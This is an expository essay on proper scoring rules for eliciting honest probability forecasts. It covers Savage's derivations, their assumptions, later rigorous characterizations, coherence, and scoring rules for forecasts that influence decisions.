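In the rainfall example, a respondent who expects 40 and announces 50 loses as much as one who expects 50 and announces 40. Few rules have this symmetry. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who believes rain has probability 0.7 and reports 0.9 loses about 0.15, while someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 loses about 0.12. Under the quadratic rule both lose 0.04.

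Savage proved that symmetry singles out the quadratic rule. For one quantity, setting the two losses equal gives

2(J(m) − J(x)) = (m − x)(J′(m) + J′(x)).

Differentiating with respect to m and rearranging gives J′(m) − J′(x) = (m − x)J″(m). Differentiating with respect to x instead gives the same equation with J″(x) in place of J″(m). So J″ is constant, which means that J is quadratic and the loss is a constant times (m − x)². In terms of the price schedule, the questioner must offer shares at the same density at every price. Gneiting and Raftery cite the two-outcome case of this result as a test of which measures of distance between forecasts can come from a proper rule.

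With three or more outcomes, a symmetric rule can still treat some errors as more serious than others, for instance by penalizing confusing rain with sun more than confusing rain with cloud. *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) rules this out by requiring that a forecaster who is certain of one outcome receive a penalty of 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, whichever outcomes are involved. Brier's score, suitably scaled, is the only symmetric rule that meets this requirement.

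The symmetry of the quadratic rule is a reason to choose it only if the questioner wants symmetry. Many businesses would lose different amounts from the two mistakes, and paying the respondent a share of such a business gives a different proper rule.

### What the theorem assumes

Savage's derivation assumes that the respondent has definite probabilities, that these obey the laws of probability, and that she values money in proportion to its amount. It also assumes that she has no other stake in her answer or in the outcome, and that someone will eventually observe the outcome. The last condition can fail when the forecast determines whether anyone observes the outcome.

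It is a strong assumption that people have definite probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second that it is above one third. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* recounts that decision theorists accepted Savage's theory so quickly that he did not have to defend it. He still regarded vagueness as a major obstacle, even for people trying to discover their own probabilities. He thought that frequent practice with proper scoring rules helped, but admitted that this would be hard to test and even hard to state precisely.

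The assumption about money fails for anyone who dislikes risk. Suppose a forecaster's utility is the square root of her payment, she has no other wealth, and she believes rain has a probability of 0.7. Under the rule 1 − (X − q)², she chooses q to maximize

0.7√(2q − q²) + 0.3√(1 − q²),

and reports about 0.65. Moving her report towards one half works as insurance, because a report of exactly one half earns 0.75 whether or not it rains.

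Small stakes reduce this distortion. If the same forecaster has ten times the largest possible payment, and her utility is the square root of her total wealth, she reports about 0.696. Savage hoped that small or even symbolic payments, on top of an expert's usual fee, would be enough. But small stakes do not help if the forecaster's wealth depends on the weather. Suppose she is a farmer who will be four times as rich if it rains. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to her after rain as after a dry day, and she reports about 0.54 even when only pennies are at stake.

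Fang and colleagues note another remedy: a questioner who knows the forecaster's utility function can apply its inverse to the score and pay the result. For the forecaster with square-root utility and no other wealth, he pays the square of the quadratic score. An honest report of 0.7 then earns about 0.83 if it rains and 0.26 if it does not. Her utilities from these payments are the original scores, 0.91 and 0.51, so honesty is again best. This still assumes that she weighs outcomes by her probabilities. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* studies people who distort probabilities when they choose, and finds that a rule fitted to their utility leads them to report the distorted weights. A questioner who knows how they distort probabilities can work back to their real beliefs.

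Experimenters can also avoid measuring utility. *Explaining the BDM* recommends a series of choices between a prize if the event occurs and a stated chance of the same prize. The experimenter picks one choice at random and carries it out. Since the respondent can only win the prize or not, the shape of her utility function does not matter. Her strategy is to switch to the stated chance once it exceeds some value q. If she believes the event has probability p, and all chances from zero to one are equally likely to be drawn, she wins with probability pq + (1 − q²)/2, which is highest at q = p. The method is a price schedule in which she trades chances of a prize instead of dollars.

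Other stakes in the report are harder to remove. In Savage's example, a student competing for a single prize wants to maximize her chance of having the top score, and the answers that do this may differ from those that maximize her expected score. A client can also spoil an honest expert's incentives by adjusting her forecasts for suspected optimism or pessimism. Savage thought that the two "may well be on the escalator to perdition" if she notices and starts adjusting her forecasts in advance.

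### Which proper rule to use

For three outcomes, there are as many proper rules as there are convex functions over a triangle. Savage found the question of which rule to choose "surprisingly unproductive". An ideal respondent gives the same answer under every strictly proper rule, however small the payments, so any reason to prefer one rule must come from how real people fall short of the ideal. He thought even real people need not think much about the rule's details if they understand personal probability and know that honesty is in their interest.

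Respondents may still put more work into some parts of the answer than others. Suppose a match can end in a win, a loss or a tie, and the contract pays almost nothing after a tie. The respondent then has little reason to think about the probability of a tie, and can concentrate on whether a win is more likely than a loss. That suits a questioner who mainly wants to know who will win if there is no tie. Savage suggested that the rule should reward the respondent most for working on what the questioner most wants to know, and that the respondent should be able to see this. He proposed two contracts for the match, a small one on whether there is a tie and a larger one on who wins if there is not. Together they form a single scoring rule, but people may find them easier to understand separately.

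Savage doubted that any rule would elicit very small probabilities through money alone. Suppose an expert thinks a disaster has a probability of two in a million. Under the quadratic rule, reporting zero lowers her expected payoff by four trillionths of a unit. Even at a million dollars per unit, the expected loss is four millionths of a dollar. Larger stakes would bring back the problem of utility.

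One way around this difficulty with very small probabilities is to ask about many cases at once. Savage could not have made a meaningful bet that the newly married Smiths would have quadruplets, but he could estimate that the next million American births would include about two sets. He thought this helped much less than it seemed to, because an expert on multiple births would take into account that Mrs Smith was very young and herself a twin, and could not find many similar cases to count. The infinite penalties of the logarithmic rule troubled him less, since the questioner can forbid reported probabilities below, say, one in a thousand.

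## After 1971: a rigorous theorem, and forecasts that change what is observed

McCarthy and Savage both left the theorem incomplete. Waggoner (2021) points out in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* that McCarthy said any convex function would work if its derivative were taken "in a suitable generalized sense", but did not define that sense. Savage deliberately excluded infinite payments, and therefore Good's logarithmic rule. Later authors filled these gaps and also examined two of Savage's assumptions: that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and that someone will eventually observe the outcome.

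### Infinite scores, corners and rainfall

The logarithmic rule's value function has no ordinary subgradient at the edge of the probability simplex, where some outcome has probability zero. For rain and dry weather, the function is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with 0 ln 0 counted as zero. It is finite everywhere, but its graph becomes vertical as p approaches 0 or 1, so any line of finite slope that touches it at either end rises above it somewhere. The payments for a report that rain is impossible therefore cannot be calculated from an ordinary subgradient.

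Gneiting and Raftery solve this by limiting where infinities can occur. They call a rule regular if all its payments are finite, except that S(p, i) may be minus infinity when pᵢ = 0. An honest forecaster then risks an infinite penalty only on outcomes she considers impossible. Those outcomes add nothing to her expected score, so it stays finite. Payments of plus infinity are never allowed, because a report that could receive one would be a best report for everyone who gave that outcome any chance.

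Their theorem states that a regular rule is proper exactly when its payments follow Savage's formula,

S(p, i) = G(p) − G′(p)·p + G′ᵢ(p)

for some convex function G on the simplex with subgradients G′(p), where G′(p)·p is the average slope. A slope G′ᵢ(p) may be minus infinity where pᵢ = 0, so the theorem now covers the logarithmic rule. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex.

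Good's rule also shows why G need not be homogeneous. The slopes of the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ are ln pᵢ + 1, and the economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1959 that these differ from Good's payments, which are ln pᵢ. Hendrickson and Buehler replied that the homogeneous version of the function does have the right slopes. Savage's formula works without that change because it subtracts the average slope. Here the average slope is G(p) + 1, so the payment is G(p) − (G(p) + 1) + ln pᵢ + 1, which equals ln pᵢ.

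Corners in the graph of G cause less difficulty. The zero-one rule, for example, gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, and divides the 1 equally among tied outcomes. With two outcomes, the value function is the larger of p and 1 − p, which has a corner at one half. Any slope g between −1 and 1 is a subgradient there, and the formula then gives a score of (1 + g)/2 for rain and (1 − g)/2 for dry weather. Equal division corresponds to g = 0, but any other g in this range also gives a proper rule, because a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is one half expects a score of 0.5 whatever g is. The rule is not strictly proper, since the graph is straight on both sides of the corner.

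For infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible amount of rainfall, an integral replaces the weighted average in the formula. One rule of this kind is the continuous ranked probability score. For each threshold, it applies the squared penalty to the forecaster's probability that rainfall will not exceed that threshold, and then adds up the penalties over all thresholds. If x is the actual rainfall, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, the total penalty is

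E|X − x| − ½E|X − X′|,

where E stands for the average over the draws.

The continuous ranked probability score is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite average. Under this score, a forecaster who claims to be sure of 40 millimetres of rain gets a penalty of 40 if the rainfall is 0 or 80, while one who gives those two amounts probability one half each gets a penalty of only 20 in either case. Savage's price schedule could not distinguish these two forecasters.

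For two outcomes, Mark Schervish gave another description of proper rules in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Suppose a builder should cover a wall whenever the probability of rain exceeds a threshold t. Leaving it uncovered in rain costs 1 − t, and covering it needlessly costs t. If the builder relies on a forecaster who reports q, rain causes a loss for every threshold above q, and dry weather causes a loss for every threshold below it. Schervish proved that, under mild continuity conditions, every proper rule adds up such losses over many thresholds:

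S(q, rain) = S(1, rain) − ∫ (1 − t) ν(dt), over thresholds from q to 1,

S(q, dry) = S(0, dry) − ∫ t ν(dt), over thresholds from 0 to q,

where ν is the weight on each threshold. The rule is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds has some weight. A constant weight of 2 gives the quadratic penalties (1 − q)² and q². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives ln q and ln(1 − q). These weights match the density of shares in Savage's price schedule, so each price at which he offered shares corresponds to a yes-or-no decision that the forecast might guide.

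### Which functions and which forecasts

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, proved that any scoring rule that is proper for a set of distributions extends to a proper rule for all their mixtures. Knowing that a forecaster's probabilities belong to a limited set therefore gives a client new proper rules only if the limits also rule out some mixtures of distributions. If people held beliefs only in whole percentages, for example, the possible proper rules would be the same as if they could hold any probability. Frongillo and Kash also proved that when the set already contains all its mixtures, a rule is proper if no report close to the honest one scores better.

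Both results come from a more general theorem, which applies whenever someone reports private information and her payoff, for a fixed report, is a linear function of the truth plus a constant. A forecaster's expected score has this form because it is an average weighted by her real probabilities. A bidder's gain in an auction, which depends on the true value she places on the goods, also has this form. Frongillo and Kash therefore obtain the standard descriptions of honest auctions and of proper scoring rules from the same convex functions.

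Waggoner started from a convex function and asked whether it always yields a proper rule and whether the choice of subgradient matters. Some convex functions, such as the logarithmic value function, yield no proper rule if all payments must be finite. Waggoner therefore defined subgradients that can take infinite values. With finitely many outcomes and every report on the simplex allowed, each finite convex function then yields at least one regular proper rule, and every choice of these subgradients gives one. The rules are strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex, whichever subgradients the client chooses.

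This also covers functions that jump at the edge of the simplex. Suppose a forecaster earns one point for each kind of weather to which she gives probability zero, but scores minus infinity if any of those kinds occurs. With rain, cloud and sun, her value function is 0 inside the triangle, 1 along its sides and 2 at its corners. The rule is proper because she does best by giving probability zero to exactly those outcomes she thinks impossible, but she has no reason to report her other probabilities accurately.

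Some convex functions do not work when the client restricts the reports. Suppose the client accepts probabilities of rain only from 0.25 to 0.75, and rescales the logarithmic value function to fit that range. The curve is vertical at 0.25, where rain is still possible, so the formula would pay minus infinity for rain and plus infinity for dry weather. Such a rule is not regular. Excluding reports of exactly 0.25 and 0.75 removes the problem. Waggoner's general condition for a restricted set of reports limits the directions in which the graph may be vertical.

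### Forecasts that break the laws of probability

All these theorems assume that the forecaster's real probabilities are coherent, meaning that they agree with some probability distribution. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) extended de Finetti's argument for coherence from the quadratic penalty to any continuous, strictly proper rule. A forecaster announces probabilities for finitely many events and receives the sum of the penalties for each event. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty whatever happens. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

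Suppose a forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 and rain of any kind only 0.55. These probabilities are incoherent, since heavy rain is a kind of rain. The table shows the total quadratic penalty for her forecast and for two coherent ones.

| Forecast (heavy rain, any rain) | Heavy rain | Light rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.55 (incoherent) | 0.205 | 1.105 | 1.205 |
| 0.60, 0.90 | 0.170 | 0.370 | 1.170 |
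| 0.75, 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

The proof replaces the squared distance in de Finetti's geometric argument with the gap between a convex function and its touching plane. In Savage's formula, this gap is also the expected loss from a dishonest report. The coherent forecasts fill the smallest convex region containing the points that represent the possible outcomes, and an incoherent forecast f lies outside it. If g is the point of the region with the smallest gap from f, moving from f to g lowers the penalty in every outcome by at least that gap. In the example, g is (0.75, 0.75) and the gap is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The penalty falls by exactly 0.08 after heavy rain or dry weather, and by 0.48 after light rain.

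The theorem gives the forecaster a reason to revise an incoherent forecast, but does not determine what she should believe. There are usually many better forecasts, and which one is nearest depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic penalty, the nearest forecast gives both events a probability of about 0.83 instead of 0.75.

Predd and colleagues left open what happens when the rule is not continuous. Schervish and colleagues answered with an example that adds a jump to the quadratic penalty. The penalty increases by 0.5 if an event occurs after the forecaster gave it a probability of one half or less, or fails to occur after she gave it more than one half. The rule is still strictly proper. Suppose she announces 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. Her total penalty is 1.15 if it rains and 0.95 if it does not. Announcing 0.5 for each gives 1.00 in both cases, which is worse for her if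 it stays dry. Any other coherent forecast incurs the extra 0.5 on both events in one of the two outcomes, for a total penalty above 1.5. So no coherent forecast beats hers in both outcomes, although the pair 0.55 and 0.65, which is also incoherent, does, with penalties of 1.125 and 0.925.

Schervish and colleagues proved that even with such jumps, every incoherent forecast has an alternative with a lower expected penalty in every outcome, provided forecasters may choose their announcements at random. This result requires penalties that are bounded below and do not jump where the forecast is perfect. A conditional forecast, such as the probability of flooding if it rains, adds to the penalty only when it rains.

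### The well that nobody drills

In a passage that Sono reproduces, Savage considers a geologist who advises an oil company on whether to drill. If the company will drill whatever she says, it can score her forecast with any proper rule. But if she advises against drilling and the company listens, nobody learns whether there was oil. Savage called this a seemingly "insurmountable obstacle" to using arbitrary scoring rules, and thought the problem arose everywhere. Nobody finds out how an operation would have gone if the surgeon did not attempt it, or how a student would have done if the college did not admit her.

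Suppose drilling costs $30 and oil would be worth $100, so the company drills if the geologist reports a probability of oil above 0.3. It pays her by the quadratic rule if it drills and a fixed fee if it does not. If she believes the probability is 0.1, she can report just over 0.3 and expect about 0.87 from the quadratic rule, so the fee must be at least that large to remove her incentive to exaggerate. But if she believes the probability is 0.5, she expects only 0.75 from an honest report and would advise against drilling to collect a fee of 0.87, so no fixed fee makes honest reporting her best choice in both cases.

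Savage thought that business sharing might offer a way around the obstacle. If the geologist receives 1 per cent of the profit, she gains 70 cents when the company finds oil, loses 30 cents when the well is dry, and gets nothing if the company does not drill. With probability p of oil, she expects p − 0.3 dollars from drilling, so she wants the company to drill exactly when it should. The company can pay her without knowing whether there is oil, because not drilling yields zero profit either way. But this contract gives her no reason to distinguish a probability of 0.4 from one of 0.9.

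The problem is worse when the company must choose between sites. Suppose it drills whichever has the higher reported probability of oil, and applies the quadratic rule to that site alone. The geologist believes the probability is 0.6 at the northern site and 0.05 at the southern one. If she reports honestly, the company drills in the north and she expects a score of 0.76. If she reports 0.04 for the north and 0.05 for the south, the company drills in the south and never tests her false report about the north. She then expects a score of about 0.95, because she is almost sure the southern well will be dry.

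Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this kind of choice in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), for actions that either succeed or fail. According to Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), Othman and Sandholm's solution pays 2q − q² if the chosen action succeeds and −q² if it fails, where q is the reported probability of success. This is the payment from the umbrella stall, X − (X − q)², with X now equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike the stallholder's forecaster, the geologist can influence X by steering the company to a different site. She now expects 0.36 from an honest report that leads to drilling in the north, and at most 0.0025 from drilling in the south.

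Othman and Sandholm also proved that no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the reports determine the action with certainty. The geologist could report any probability below 0.6 for the southern site without changing the decision or her payment. The company can at most give her a strict incentive to be honest about the site it drills.

### Random decisions

Chen and Kash showed that the company can get honest reports about every site if it sometimes drills at random. Suppose it drills the favoured site with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, and divides the quadratic score by the probability of drilling the site it actually drilled. The geologist's expected payment is then

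0.99 × (northern score/0.99) + 0.01 × (southern score/0.01),

or simply the sum of the expected scores for the two sites. It is as if the company always drilled both. She cannot gain by steering the decision, and she loses if she misreports either probability.

Their general theorem allows any number of actions and outcomes. Let P be the table of reported probabilities of each outcome o after each action i, and let Dᵢ(P) be the probability that the client then chooses action i. For every action with a positive probability, a regular proper rule must pay

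G(P) − G′(P):P + G′ᵢₒ(P)/Dᵢ(P),

where G is convex and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is Gneiting and Raftery's formula with an added division by the probability of the action. If an action has probability zero, the slopes for that action must be zero. Frongillo and Kash later derived the same result from their general theorem.

A strictly proper rule exists if every action has a positive probability after every report. None exists if the expert can change her report about an action the client will certainly not take without changing the probabilities of the other actions. Chen and Kash left open the remaining cases, in which some actions have probability zero but any such change would affect the decision.

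To decide at random, the company must be willing to drill a site that it believes is bad. It is hard to imagine a hospital doing the equivalent in Savage's example of surgery. The payments can also be very large. With a 1 per cent chance of drilling the worse site, a score of 1 there becomes a payment of 100 units, and a smaller chance requires an even larger payment. Savage's worry about large stakes therefore applies here too. Oesterheld and Conitzer report in *Decision Scoring Rules* that Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in 2014 that scaling the payments in this way is unavoidable.

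### Shares in the decision

Oesterheld and Conitzer study the case where an expert recommends an action and predicts its results, and the client always follows the recommendation instead of sometimes choosing at random. They proved that, apart from some extreme cases, a proper rule can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about which action is best and how much the client can expect to gain from it, not about the probability of each possible result.

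To see why, suppose one site would certainly earn $40, while another has an even chance of earning nothing or $80. A contract that paid the expert more for the certain profit would still do so if that profit were $39.99, so she would recommend the site that was slightly worse for the company. When there are only two possible results, the expected gain also determines the probability of success, so this limit does not matter and Othman and Sandholm's payment can elicit a probability.

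Every proper rule of this kind gives or sells the expert shares in the client's project. It works like Savage's price schedule for rainfall, with the client's gain in place of rainfall. If the client offers shares at every price, the number she buys shows the profit she expects from her recommendation. Savage's schedule could also give a respondent a negative number of shares, so that she gained when the quantity was low. Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules must exclude this, because such an expert would want the project to fail. An expert with a positive number of shares strictly prefers to recommend the best action.

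Consulting several experts creates further difficulties. One method is a market in which each trader can change the current forecast and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Chen and Kash report an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives two actions success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, while a trader believes the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75. Raising the 0.3 to 0.75 would earn her nothing, because the client would still take the first action and never try the second. If she raises it to 0.81 instead, the client switches to the second action, which she believes is worse, and she expects to profit because 0.81 is a better forecast for that action than 0.3.

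Oesterheld and Conitzer extended their result to several experts, in situations where the others' information does not restrict what an expert might believe about the actions. Each expert's payment must again amount to a non-negative holding of shares in the project. A company that wants honest advice from such a group therefore cannot let any of them bet against the project.
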